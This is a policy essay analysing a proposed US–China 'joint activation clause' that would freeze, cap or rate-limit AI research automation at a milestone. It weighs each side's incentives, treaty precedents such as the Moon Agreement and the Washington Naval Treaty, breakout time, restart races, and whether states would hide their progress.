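These estimates measure models in general, but the milestone concerns AI research automation, where the lead could be longer or shorter. It could be longer because running thousands of automated researchers takes a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in a year as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. The lead could be shorter because much of AI research is programming, where, in ChinaTalk's view, Chinese laboratories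 have copied most and come closest to catching up. Even if a company hides its model's reasoning, customers can see which files the model edits and which tests it runs, and can train another model on that.

### What the leader would be giving up

An American negotiator could make a strong case against the clause without denying that automated research is dangerous. An eight-month lead allows the United States to be careful, because it can spend some of that time testing models and strengthening its defences without being overtaken. Under a ceiling, it would give up its whole lead over its rival in exchange for a promise. If the rival broke that promise, the United States would have no lead left to help it respond, and withdrawing from the treaty wouldn't restore the old one. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, as putting the American lead at only six to nine months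 and saying that every month counts.

In his call for pacing, Dario Amodei similarly argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, and should therefore keep that lead as large as possible. IFP adds that a larger lead would give Washington more leverage in international talks.

The weak point in waiting for a larger lead is that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian), a GovAI researcher recounts asking people in Washington, "How far ahead is far ahead?" None of them had a clear answer. She thinks their policies imply that a larger lead is always better. She expects "get ahead first" to become a standing objection to any limit on speed, because fear of China draws on much more than benchmark scores. If she is right, a government that refuses the clause because an eight-month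 lead is too short would find another reason to refuse with a twenty-month lead.

A freeze addresses much of the leading state's complaint because it preserves that state's lead. The leading state still loses the medicines, revenue and any military advantage that the next year of research would have brought, and it still has to trust the inspectors.

The lead may also be less secure than it looks, since capable states can already steal model weights. IFP thinks foreign governments would probably make a model able to automate AI research a priority target, and a successful theft could remove most of an eight-month lead in a day. A leader that takes this risk seriously gives up less by accepting a ceiling, though it may well decide to spend money on security before signing anything.

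ChinaTalk argues that if American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones would have fewer new advances to copy and would probably slow down too. It concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies and keep some lead without necessarily needing an agreement with China. This is a serious challenge to the clause, because a leader that can safely stop alone has little reason to negotiate a joint stop. However, this approach works only for a limited time, because a follower that keeps advancing, even slowly, will eventually pass a leader that has stopped.

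### Why the follower might refuse second place

A Chinese negotiator would first consider what the leading state could do with its lead. Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, describe a race whose winner might gain unchallengeable military dominance, so that coming second could mean annihilation in a war. To a government that believes this, a treaty that preserves an eight-month gap would be an obligation to remain vulnerable. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026), which they wrote together, accordingly argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual one.

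The state that is behind also has a historical reason for suspicion. A columnist in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recalls remarking in Beijing on how slowly the two Cold War superpowers had moved towards coordinating on nuclear weapons. A counterpart there answered that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". One remark in an opinion column is weak evidence of government policy, but it shows how what Americans see as an arms control success can look to others like a step towards defeat.

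American proposals do little to calm this fear. Alongside its advice on the dialogue with Beijing, IFP recommends stricter controls on chips and chipmaking machines to lengthen the American lead. If a clause froze AI development for twelve months while leaving those controls in place, both states would look equally restrained, but the leader would improve its position during the stop and restart with far more computing power.

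The second complaint is that the clause would stop laboratories that didn't create the danger. A Chinese laboratory nowhere near the milestone would have to halt because an American company had crossed it. Critics can reasonably ask why the American company shouldn't be the only one to stop.

A reasonable answer to this is that the follower accepts restraint in exchange for the leader's. In the example, the follower gives up twelve months of progress under a freeze, while the leader gives up what might have been twenty-four. If the danger is loss of control over AI systems, the follower is also exposed to an accident in the leader's laboratories. The answer fails if the follower doubts that the leader would have accelerated, or thinks the leader would have had to stop anyway for its own safety.

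The length of the freeze matters a great deal. China has lived with a gap of four to fourteen months since 2023, so a one-year freeze that holds the gap at eight months would prolong a situation it already tolerates. A freeze with no end date would make that situation permanent. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1998 that states bargain harder over an agreement's terms the longer it will last, because each will have to live with a bad agreement for longer. A clause meant to last for decades could therefore be harder to sign than one that expires, even if their first twelve months are the same.

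China may also care less about the frontier than people in the American debate assume. In testimony to a US House committee in April, Kyle Chan described Chinese policymakers as running several AI races and paying more attention to efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in the physical world. A limit on automated frontier research would not affect most of that work. But he attributes this focus partly to shortages of computing power and capital, so it might change if those shortages eased.

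### Promises from a state that is growing stronger

Even if both governments liked the terms, each would have to believe that the other would keep them after the balance of power shifted. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell asked why states fight when fighting destroys things they could have divided. One answer is that a state that expects to become much stronger can't credibly promise to respect today's bargain. Both sides know it will be able to demand a better one later, so the state that is losing ground may prefer a confrontation now.

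In a hypothetical example, two states divide 100 points a year for ten years. Either can force a confrontation, in which the winner takes all the points from then on and each side loses 100 points. Each state currently has a 50 percent chance of winning, so a confrontation now is worth 50 percent of 1,000 points minus 100, or 400 points, to each. Both would do better by splitting the points 450 to 550 over the ten years.

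Now suppose that one state will grow so strong by next year that its rival's chance of winning falls to 20 percent. The rival could then demand only what it would get from a confrontation, which is 80 points (20 percent of the remaining 900, minus 100). The rising state can try to prevent a confrontation now by giving up all of this year's 100 points. That brings the rival's total to 180, far below the 400 it can expect from a confrontation today. The rising state would gladly promise 450 points over ten years, but next year it would have no reason to keep that promise.

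If the rival's chance fell only to 45 percent, waiting would be worth up to 405 points, so the rival would wait. The bargain breaks down because the shift in power is large and quick compared with the benefits of peace. Between nuclear powers, the confrontation might be sabotage of data centres, a blockade of chip supplies or a crash programme to catch up, rather than a war.

Progress may become very fast after the milestone in a joint activation clause is reached, so Powell's problem is likely to be worst at that point. A leader that has just automated its research knows that a few months of unrestrained work might put it beyond its rival's reach, and its rival knows this too. Neither party faced this temptation when they signed the treaty, perhaps years earlier.

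A freeze holds relative power steady as long as the states obey it, but the leader could break out at any time and gain ground quickly. Under a ceiling, the follower grows stronger, and the leader has to consider whether a rival that accepted the ceiling while eight months behind will still accept it after catching up. Powell treats disputes over sources of power, such as strategic territory, as a case of the same mechanism, because a state that makes a concession today is weaker in every later negotiation. AI capability is plausibly such a source of power.

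A rate limit looks best from this point of view because it keeps shifts in power small enough for each side to react. In the example, it means a fall to 45 percent instead of 20. But the argument is partly circular, because the limit slows the shift only if the stronger state obeys it, which is what the other side doubted in the first place. Inspection can partly solve this problem if it reveals a breach while the injured state can still respond.

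### Signing before anyone knows who will be first

States would quarrel less over terms if they agreed to them before knowing which state would be ahead. In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argue that people who are uncertain about their future positions find it easier to agree on general rules, because the rules could end up helping or constraining any of them. A state that might fall behind has reason to want a clause that stops the leader.

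Suppose that without a treaty, the first state to cross the milestone gets 7 points and the other gets nothing. Under a treaty that freezes both states, the first gets 6 and the other gets 2. A state that gives itself an even chance of crossing first expects 4 points with the treaty and 3.5 without it, so it signs. A state that gives itself a 90 percent chance expects 5.6 with the treaty and 6.3 without it, so it refuses. With these numbers, a state signs only if it thinks its chance of crossing first is two thirds or less.

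Early signing doesn't solve Powell's problem, though. Once the milestone arrives, the leader knows that it is the leader. It gets 6 points by complying and 7 by breaking the treaty, the same as if it had signed the day before. Signing early can give the parties time to set up inspections, pass domestic laws and make a breach less attractive, but they gain very little if they don't use that time.

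By late 2026 there was also little uncertainty left about which state would reach the milestone first. Every frontier model since 2023 had been American, and so were the two companies publishing figures on automated research. If the milestone were a few years away at most, as company leaders expected, both governments would give the United States far better odds than two in three. Qian examines the advantages most often claimed for China, including talent, electricity and data, and finds none that would change the order at the frontier during a slowdown. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, according to IFP, but it lacks the chips to use that electricity for AI. 80,000 Hours says that the United States makes about fifty times as much AI computing power as China.

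It is uncertain which state will be ahead, since the theft of a model could suddenly reverse the order and a hidden project might already have done so. If full automation comes only in 2032, as in METR's simple forecast, Chinese chipmaking has several more years to improve. The states might also be unsure how long a lead will last once both have automated their research. The leader would therefore be harder to predict for a clause covering several later milestones than for a clause about the next one. A Chinese negotiator might value that uncertainty, while an American negotiator would probably see it as a reason to postpone agreeing on the later milestones.

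The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967, two and a half years before anyone landed on the Moon. The treaty forbids states to claim territory there. Both countries were racing to arrive first, neither could be certain of winning, and the rule protected whichever of them lost. Agreement was also easier because neither had much practical use for lunar territory, so the likely winner was giving up little.

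### The Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement of 1979 contains something closer to a milestone clause. It declares the Moon's natural resources the common heritage of mankind, and in Article 11 the parties undertake to set up an international regime to govern the exploitation of those resources "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". The regime's purposes include sharing the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that have contributed to exploring the Moon. A technological development would thus trigger an obligation for all parties, whichever country achieved it.

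The Soviet Union and the United States stayed out of the 1979 Moon Agreement, and China later did too. The treaty should have been easy to sign early, since nobody was about to mine the Moon or could say when mining would be profitable. It entered into force in 1984 after only five ratifications, and it had seventeen parties once Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024.

In the United States, much of the opposition to the Moon Agreement concerned who would write the later rules. The L5 Society, which campaigned for space settlements, lobbied against it. Critics feared a body like the seabed authority that states were then negotiating in the law of the sea talks, in which countries without mining technology would have a say over mining and a share of its proceeds. They also worried that the agreement would discourage private companies from investing before those rules existed.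 In 2015, Congress gave US citizens rights to the space resources they extract, and in 2020 Trump issued an executive order that rejected the agreement as neither effective nor necessary. The Soviet Union had also resisted the idea of common heritage while the agreement was being negotiated.

When the Moon Agreement was adopted in 1979, nobody knew when lunar mining would begin, but it was clear that if it came within a few decades, one of the existing space powers would probably do it. States that expected to be followers could support a duty to share the benefits, while the likely leaders had strong reasons to refuse. AI in 2026 looks more like the Moon in 1979 than in 1967, when the Outer Space Treaty was signed, because forecasts disagree about when AI research will be automated but largely agree on where it will happen first.

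The agreement also left the content of the future regime open. A likely leader had to accept that many countries with nothing to mine would help negotiate it. A joint activation clause avoids that objection if its limits are written out in advance, and in a treaty between two states the leader can't be outvoted. But both sides can then calculate what the clause will require them to give up, which makes it harder for them to sign on vague goodwill.

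The trigger has never had a real test. The text does not define when exploitation is "about to become feasible", so a party that wanted to delay could always say that the moment had not come. The leading powers have not joined the treaty, so the parties have had little reason to argue about it.

The Moon Agreement's failure is also weaker evidence about AI because the leading states had less reason to want others bound. Mining the Moon offered benefits to share, and the leaders lost nothing when countries without rockets stayed unregulated. A state that leads in AI and fears loss of control has a reason to want its follower bound too, because the follower may reach the same dangerous level within a year. This shared danger is the best reason to expect a different result, but only from governments that believe the danger is real.

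### How large a lead the clause could survive

Suppose the leader does want a twelve-month stop, and the follower, unable to copy the leader, advances at the slower pace from the earlier example. The table shows where the leader would stand at the end of the year, measured in months of progress at the old pace.

| Lead at activation | Leader stops alone | Both under a ceiling | Both under a freeze |
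|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4.9 behind | Level | 2 ahead |
| 4 months | 2.9 behind | Level | 4 ahead |
| 8 months | 1.1 ahead | 1.1 ahead | 8 ahead |
| 12 months | 5.1 ahead | 5.1 ahead | 12 ahead |

A ceiling benefits a leading state whose lead is shorter than about seven months, because without the ceiling the follower would pass it during the year-long stop. A state with a longer lead gains nothing from the ceiling during that year that it couldn't get by stopping alone. If the follower can keep its old pace, for instance by copying models that are already public, the threshold rises from seven months to twelve.

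The follower should find a ceiling acceptable however far behind it is, since it could keep advancing until it reached the ceiling. It would object to a freeze, and more strongly the larger the lead. A gap of two or three months is about the size of the uncertainty over unreleased models, so the follower might hope that it isn't behind. At eight months, it might accept a freeze that ends on a fixed date, because it has lived with such a gap for years. At eighteen months, it would have little reason to agree, because a freeze would keep it further behind than it has been at any time since 2023.

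Both sides could therefore plausibly accept the clause if the lead is no more than about seven to twelve months. If the lead is short, either a freeze or a ceiling could work. If it is close to the upper limit, the leader would want a freeze and the follower a ceiling, and they would probably have to settle on a short freeze or a rate limit. Most estimates put the American lead in 2026 at six to nine months, which is within the acceptable range but near the point at which the leader could do without a treaty.

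The range depends on the length of the stop. For a six-month stop, it halves to about three and a half to six months, and the United States could already manage such a stop alone. For a two-year stop, it doubles to about 14 to 24 months. A joint clause is therefore most useful for long stops, which both governments would also find hardest to accept.

It also depends on the leader wanting to stop. A government that sees little danger would prefer to race at any lead, as in the second of the earlier payoff tables. The calculation further assumes that inspectors can verify the stop, that the leader is about as far ahead in AI research automation as in published models, and that it has not gained a decisive advantage before the clause activates. If AI had doubled the leader's pace several months before anyone confirmed the crossing, the gap at activation could be well over eight months.

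The United States is trying to lengthen its lead over China. If the lead reached two years, as in IFP's best case, the United States could stop for a year without being overtaken and would need China's agreement much less. China would then have even more reason to refuse a freeze.

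## Versions of the clause for unequal rivals

The United States would object to giving up its lead, and China would object to staying in second place. Negotiators could try to meet these objections by changing what the clause limits, adding a payment or a threat, or phasing in the obligations. Most of these changes help one side and hurt the other.

### A ceiling at the leader's level

A ceiling at the leader's level answers China's objection, because the follower can catch up, but it costs the United States its lead.

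The United States may lose its lead only temporarily, because a ceiling evens out the two countries' models but not their data centres. IFP estimates that the American advantage in computing power would by itself support a lead of about thirteen months, so if the United States kept its chips, it could expect to pull ahead again once the ceiling ended. That makes the ceiling easier for Washington to accept, but a Chinese negotiator could make the same calculation and ask for a limit on chips as well.

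The follower also has to know where the ceiling is. American companies keep their best models in house, so the US government would have to disclose how capable those models are. If it understated their capabilities, Chinese laboratories would have to stop at a lower level while American ones kept their better models.

A common limit on training compute would avoid this problem, but models would keep improving under it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke points out that this would happen even if the limit were below the size of today's training runs, because developers would find better data and algorithms. The leader would probably find them faster, since its AI already does more of the research, so it could slowly rebuild its lead without breaking the limit.

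### A required distance from danger

The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a nuclear bomb. Arms control experts call this interval the breakout time. If Iran had raced to build a bomb, other governments would have had that long to notice and respond.

A proposal published shortly before the US–China summit of September 2026 would set the limit for AI in the same way. Breakout time would be the time a skilled, well-funded team needs to get from the best permitted AI to dangerous AI, meaning AI that can carry out recursive self-improvement without people or enable biological attacks. It would have to be at least two to three years, to allow for overestimates. If an estimate of three years turned out to be one, slow institutions would still have time to act, but they might not if an estimate of one year turned out to be four months.

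The calculation depends on how far the permitted models are from the dangerous level, how many chips a cheat could gather, and how much those models would speed up its research. Suppose the best permitted model is twelve months of progress short of the dangerous level, measured at the ordinary pace of development. A secret project with few chips works at half that pace, so it would need 24 months. But if its models double its pace at the halfway point, the first half takes twelve months and the second takes six, so the project needs only 18 months.

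The parties could lengthen the breakout time in two ways. If the pace of progress is proportional to the number of chips, halving the chips any project can gather would double the breakout time from 18 to 36 months. Alternatively, the parties could lower the limit on model capability by six months of progress. If a secret project would advance at only a quarter of the ordinary pace over that stretch because its models are weaker, this would add 24 months, for a total of 42. A treaty that allows fewer chips could thus allow stronger models, and vice versa.

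Breakout time addresses the leader's fear that a follower will catch up under a ceiling and then cheat, because it gives the leader time to react. It gives the follower the same protection against a leader that has just automated its research. But the leader makes most of the sacrifice. The proposal's author thinks recursive self-improvement is only one or two years away, considers that too close, and would destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models. If the leader were eight months ahead and the limit were set six months below its level, the leader would lose six months of progress, while the follower could still advance by two months.

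Setting the limit much lower would be of little use, because anyone can download open-weight models and no treaty can recall them. By the proposal's estimate, these models are six to eight months behind the best closed ones. Any further restriction would have to come from limits on chips. Controlling new chips is feasible because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced ones, and it makes only about 60 machines a year. Chips already in use are harder to track.

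Measurement is the main weakness. Inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium and count its centrifuges, but nobody can measure the distance to an AI capability that doesn't exist yet. Any estimate would also change whenever someone published a more efficient training method. The proposal would therefore let the supervising authority lower the limit, if necessary by ordering the newest permitted model destroyed. Each order would start a new dispute, and inspectors could not prove that every copy of the model was gone.

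### A share in the leader's systems

The follower might accept second place more readily if it received a share of the leader's gains. While the clause is active, the leader could give the follower access to its best models or part of the income from them. MacAskill's convention offers a smaller concession, which is a seat at the talks for countries that pause.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This promise is half of a joint activation clause, because the leader's progress creates an obligation for the follower but doesn't require the leader to stop.

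According to its charter, OpenAI could make such a promise because it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build the technology safely and for everyone's benefit. Governments rarely see a rival's success this way, so China would want a guaranteed share instead of goodwill.

The promise's current status is unclear. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the same wording. But the five principles that Altman (2026) set out in April in *Our principles* omit the promise, as Desmarais (2026) also noticed in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. In June, OpenAI (2026) said in its public policy agenda that those five principles guide its work. The closest they come to the promise is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding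 further". That expectation has no trigger and does not oblige OpenAI to assist a rival.

Even in its original form, the promise left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was close enough and shared its values. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had a firmer milestone. If OpenAI declared it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), Microsoft could lose some of its rights to OpenAI's models and products. The companies changed this clause twice before anyone reached the milestone, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026). In October 2025 Microsoft secured its rights until 2032. In April 2026 the companies dropped the clause, along with the independent panel that would have confirmed the milestone and OpenAI's duty to announce it. Microsoft no longer risked losing access over a disputed definition of AGI, and OpenAI became free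 to sell through other cloud providers.

A follower has reason to worry if its share depends on a future milestone, because the leader can try to renegotiate as the milestone approaches and its own bargaining position improves. If the share takes the form of access to models, the leader can cut it off at any time, and the follower can use it to train copies while it lasts. A share of income avoids the copying, but money would not reassure a government that fears military defeat.

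### A threat to slow the follower

Salib and Goldstein want the United States to offer China a mutual deal, backed by a threat to deliberately slow China's AI progress. The obvious ways to do this are tighter chip controls and measures against distillation.

The threat of throttling makes a freeze look much better to China. If both countries would otherwise keep their old pace, a freeze does nothing for China's relative position. But if throttling would halve China's pace for a year, China would make six months of progress while the United States made twelve, and without a freeze an eight-month gap would grow to fourteen months.

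This works only if China believes that Washington will carry out the threat if China refuses to sign and drop it if China signs. There are reasons to doubt both. IFP wants stricter chip controls in any case, and Anthropic argues for keeping the American advantage instead of trading it. If China expects the controls to tighten whatever it does, it has no reason to make concessions to avoid them.

Washington has also loosened its chip controls for little in return. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let China buy more advanced chips. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributes this decision to fear of trade disruption. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), Trump had already won a trade truce that October without offering any chips. In late November 2026 the United States was still restricting high-end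 chips but allowing some licensed sales, including Nvidia's H200, according to VOA.

The threat will probably weaken with time. China's plan to build its own AI supply chain is older than the American controls, and its government has signalled that it will make customers keep using Huawei's chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Washington therefore probably has more leverage now than it will later, which is a reason to negotiate soon. But a threat to weaken China quickly creates the situation Powell described, in which a state that expects to lose ground may prefer a confrontation now. Even a successful threat only makes refusing the deal worse for China, which would still be in second place after signing unless the deal itself let it catch up.

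### Several milestones with light duties first

A treaty could set several milestones instead of a single one that triggers a halt. For example, every party might have to notify the others and exchange test methods once AI led 10 percent of any laboratory's research. The parties would admit inspectors at 25 percent and accept a rate limit at 50 percent, and they would halt only when AI worked without review. These percentages are placeholders.

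The leader would keep its lead and most of its freedom through the early steps, and the follower would not have to stop work in its laboratories until the danger was much closer. Both would give up some secrecy sooner, and the leader would lose more because it has more secrets to protect.

The US and Chinese governments have already discussed incident alerts and shared testing practice, which are duties light enough for the first step. In the speech that described these duties, Bessent said the need "to engage in new areas of risk management" will grow as the technology advances, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would fit a treaty with several steps, though he named no milestone for the next step.

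OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes something similar for companies, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. A laboratory that was behind could still advance to the next threshold, so each threshold would act as a temporary ceiling.

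OpenAI would measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of ten. Evaluators could calculate the score on the same texts for any model they had access to. But like training compute, perplexity doesn't measure how much research a laboratory has handed over to a model. The proposal also leaves open, according to Constantin, the questions that two rival governments would find hardest: where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

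Light first duties would show less about whether a rival can be trusted than their supporters hope. Suppose the United States thinks China is equally likely to honour the final halt or to cheat on it. Suppose also that an honest government would carry out a light duty 95 percent of the time, and that one planning to cheat later would do so 80 percent of the time, because the duty demands little. If China complies, the American estimate of the chance that it is honest rises only from 50 to 54 percent. If the duty were so burdensome that a government planning to cheat would comply only 20 percent of the time, while an honest one still complied 95 percent of the time, the estimate would rise to 83 percent.

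An early breach would be more informative, because the estimate would fall to 20 percent if China failed to carry out the light duty. The first step would also test the notice and inspection procedures before much depended on them, which may be its main value.

Speed is also a problem. On the path Anthropic reported for 2026, a laboratory would have crossed the first two milestones within half a year, so the parties might still be arguing about the first set of notices when the inspectors were due.

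A crisis could also reverse the order, so that heavy restrictions come first. Some people who work on verification expect a frightened government to want them at once, through a rough interim deal reached in two to four weeks and meant to gain about three months. Inspectors, satellites and spies would have to do most of the checking, and a more durable agreement would follow. Light duties agreed beforehand would still help, because each side would already know whom to call and which data centres to inspect.

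### Who restarts fastest

A government deciding whether to stop will also consider where it will stand when the stop ends. Suppose a ceiling has brought two states level by the end of a twelve-month stop, but State A spent the year building data centres and preparing training runs while State B did not. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. State A therefore gets a head start of at least four months without having broken any limit on training.

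Stockpiled chips make this worse. If the United States doubled its chips during the stop while export controls kept China's constant, the rough rule from IFP's figures implies that the eventual US lead would be about three months longer than if neither had added any. If both doubled their chips, neither would gain on the other, but a training run that used to take six months could take three. The stop would then end with the sudden jump in capabilities it was supposed to prevent.

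A known end date encourages developers to prepare for a restart. Finke expects those who are confident that a treaty will lapse to spend its last months doing so. The parties might have to restrict those preparations as well, which would make the treaty harder to enforce. They could also count new chips and keep them switched off. Some proposals would give the signatories joint control of the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any one of them could halt development by withholding its key. Finke assumes that no such system exists yet.

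The stop could end when a condition is met instead of on a set date, but each condition gives somebody a way to prolong or end it. Progress in safety research is the most relevant condition, but the parties would argue about how much is enough. If lifting the limits required an absence of AI incidents, a state that wanted the stop to continue could stage an incident. If it required creating a joint international project, any state whose membership was required could keep the treaty in force by staying out. A follower whose chip industry is growing would want the stop to last until it was ready to compete, and the leader would want it to end before then.

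Finke recommends a mixture in which the limits would run for five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could agree to a two-year extension or let the treaty end. A party could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because a state outside the treaty might need only that long to build a data centre and catch up. If there were no such state, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

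These terms are risky between two unequal rivals because the limits expire unless both states agree to extend them. The state better prepared for a restart could reject every condition and wait. That would probably be the United States, because of its chips. Finke also envisages raising the limit in small steps, which would reduce the advantage because a state with idle data centres could not use them all at once.

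When one state withdraws from a treaty, it is free while the others remain bound. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 avoided this by letting any party end the treaty for everyone after about fourteen years, with two years' notice. Japan, which was allowed only three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain, gave notice in 1934. That year its navy began designing the Yamato class, the largest battleships ever built, and it started building the first in November 1937, less than a year after the limits ended. The shared exit freed the other parties at the same time as Japan, but it didn't stop Japan from preparing early.

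### The AI Futures Project's plan for 2040

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed plan for slowing down and later continuing. It recommends a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, according to Axios' *First look*. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, countries first declare their computing infrastructure, the whole world then pauses new training runs, and training resumes after long negotiations, with companies publishing their algorithms and giving access to their models.

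The plan would narrow the gap between the powers. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists comparable levels of capability across countries among the plan's principles. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so the leader would keep its trained models but share the methods behind them. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a METR staff member, says this would require the United States to willingly give up much of its lead over China. Trump has said he will not open American work to China, so his administration would be unlikely to agree.

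Once the algorithms are public, chips matter more. The plan would audit at least 98.5 percent of each side's chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). But the same unaudited percentage is a larger amount of computing power for the side that has more. If the United States has ten times as much as China, its unaudited 1.5 percent could equal 15 percent of China's total.

The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" for the end of the deal. Each side would put data centres where the other could destroy them. If the deal failed, the chips built since it began would be destroyed, so neither side could benefit from a stockpile. This is the most direct answer to the restart problem in any of these proposals, and also the most dangerous. The scenario places Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical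 Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such vulnerable sites invite seizure, sabotage or destruction during a false alarm. A critique also titled *AI 2040* argues that the plan has no decision procedures and so contains only half a deal.

### What each side would keep

| Version | The leader keeps | The follower keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling at the leader's level | Its models and chips, but not its lead | The freedom to catch up |
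| Required distance from danger | Models below the limit, and a capped number of chips | Most of its models, and any room left below the limit |
| Freeze with a share for the follower | Its lead, minus what the follower learns from access | Income or access to models, but second place |
| Freeze under threat of throttling | Its lead, and the means to renew the threat | Its supply of foreign chips, if Washington keeps its word |
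| Several milestones | Its lead until the later steps, but less secrecy | Its freedom to advance until the later steps, but less secrecy |
| The plan for 2040 | Its model weights and the chips it had before the deal | Comparable capability, through published algorithms |

Negotiators could combine these versions, for instance by pairing a short freeze with a cap on new chips, a limit that rises in steps afterwards and an exit that releases everyone at once. The United States would keep its lead during the freeze, and China would know that the lead could not grow through stockpiling. But Washington would have to stop using the pause to widen its advantage in chips, and much American policy advice from 2026 recommends widening that advantage.

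## Whether the clause makes states hide their progress

Every version of the clause depends on someone reporting that a laboratory has crossed the milestone. The government most likely to know is the one that would then have to halt that laboratory, and it could stay silent and let the work continue. When the clause binds every party, reporting the milestone also forces that government's rival to stop. This should make the government more willing to report than if the clause bound it alone, but how much more depends largely on how far ahead it is.

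### When a state would declare

The calculation here is an illustration with invented numbers. A government learns that one of its laboratories has crossed the milestone, and nobody abroad knows yet. Its decision depends on five quantities:

- *c* is what the state loses by stopping its own work.
- *r* is what it gains from its rival's stopping.
- *h* is the harm to itself that it avoids, such as an accident in its own laboratory.
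- *q* is the chance that others find a hidden crossing, which activates the clause anyway.
- *s* is the extra penalty for having hidden it.

If the state declares, it gets *r* + *h* − *c*. If it hides the crossing and the secret holds, nothing changes, which counts as zero. If others find out, it gets *r* + *h* − *c* − *s*. Hiding is therefore worth *q*(*r* + *h* − *c* − *s*) on average, and declaring is better when

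*r* + *h* + *qs*/(1 − *q*) > *c*.

The term *qs*/(1 − *q*) measures how strongly the risk of discovery deters hiding. If the penalty *s* is 2, the term equals 2 when the chance of discovery *q* is 50 percent, 8 when it is 80 percent, and 18 when it is 90 percent.

Let *c* be 10, *h* 3, *q* 50 percent and *s* 2. A self-binding trigger leaves the rival free to catch up, so a loss *x* replaces the gain *r* and is added to *c*.

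| Situation | For declaring | For hiding | The state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near parity, joint clause (*r* = 6) | 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 | 10 | Declares |
| Near parity, self-binding trigger (*x* = 6) | 3 + 2 = 5 | 10 + 6 = 16 | Hides |
| Large lead, joint clause (*r* = 1) | 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 | 10 | Hides |

When states are nearly level, a clause that binds every party makes a state declare the milestone if the penalty for hiding it is above 1. A clause that binds only the declaring state would need a penalty above 13. If the state has a large lead, the clause that binds every party needs a penalty above 6 or a chance of discovery above 75 percent.

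The gain *r* is small for a leader that is far ahead mainly when the clause sets a ceiling, because the follower can keep advancing until it reaches that ceiling. During a twelve-month stop, a follower that keeps its old pace is held back for ten months if it starts two months behind, but for only four if it starts eight months behind. Since the follower is also closing the gap, *r* could be negative. A freeze stops the follower at once and makes *r* larger, though a leader with a long lead already has less to fear from the follower.

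Most estimates put the American lead in 2026 at six to nine months, which is between the two joint-clause cases. Small changes in the assumptions could therefore decide whether the United States would declare, and several of the assumptions are generous.

The case for declaring near parity assumes that the rival really stops. If the declaring state gains 6 points when its rival complies but loses 6 when the rival cheats, then even near parity it should declare only if it is more than about 92 percent sure that the rival will comply. The case also assumes that hidden work brings no benefit before others discover it. If it brings just 1 point, hiding near parity is as good as declaring.

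The calculation also leaves out time. If inspectors have a 20 percent chance each month of finding a hidden crossing, they have a 49 percent chance of finding it within three months and a 93 percent chance within a year. A government that expects to be caught eventually might still hide the crossing for three months, because its automated research could advance a great deal in that time. Governments are probably more tempted to declare late than to never declare.

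The penalty is the most doubtful number, because other states would have to impose it on a country that had just used the months it hid its progress to get further ahead. That country might be able to ignore them.

### Hiding without telling a lie

A government unwilling to sign a false declaration could still hide its progress. Under the illustrative clause, for instance, a laboratory could restart the 30-day count by having someone review a single experiment on day 29. Its research would be automated for practical purposes, but its government could truthfully report that it had not reached the milestone.

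A company can stay below the milestone without evading the treaty. If the milestone is AI leading half of a laboratory's research, and a company holds the share at 49 percent by keeping people in charge of the rest, the treaty has restrained that company without activating. The clause is weaker when a company can easily lower the share without automating less. Suppose AI leads 520 of a company's 1,000 research projects. If the company buys a firm with 200 projects led by people, the AI share falls from 52 to 43 percent, although the 520 projects continue as before.

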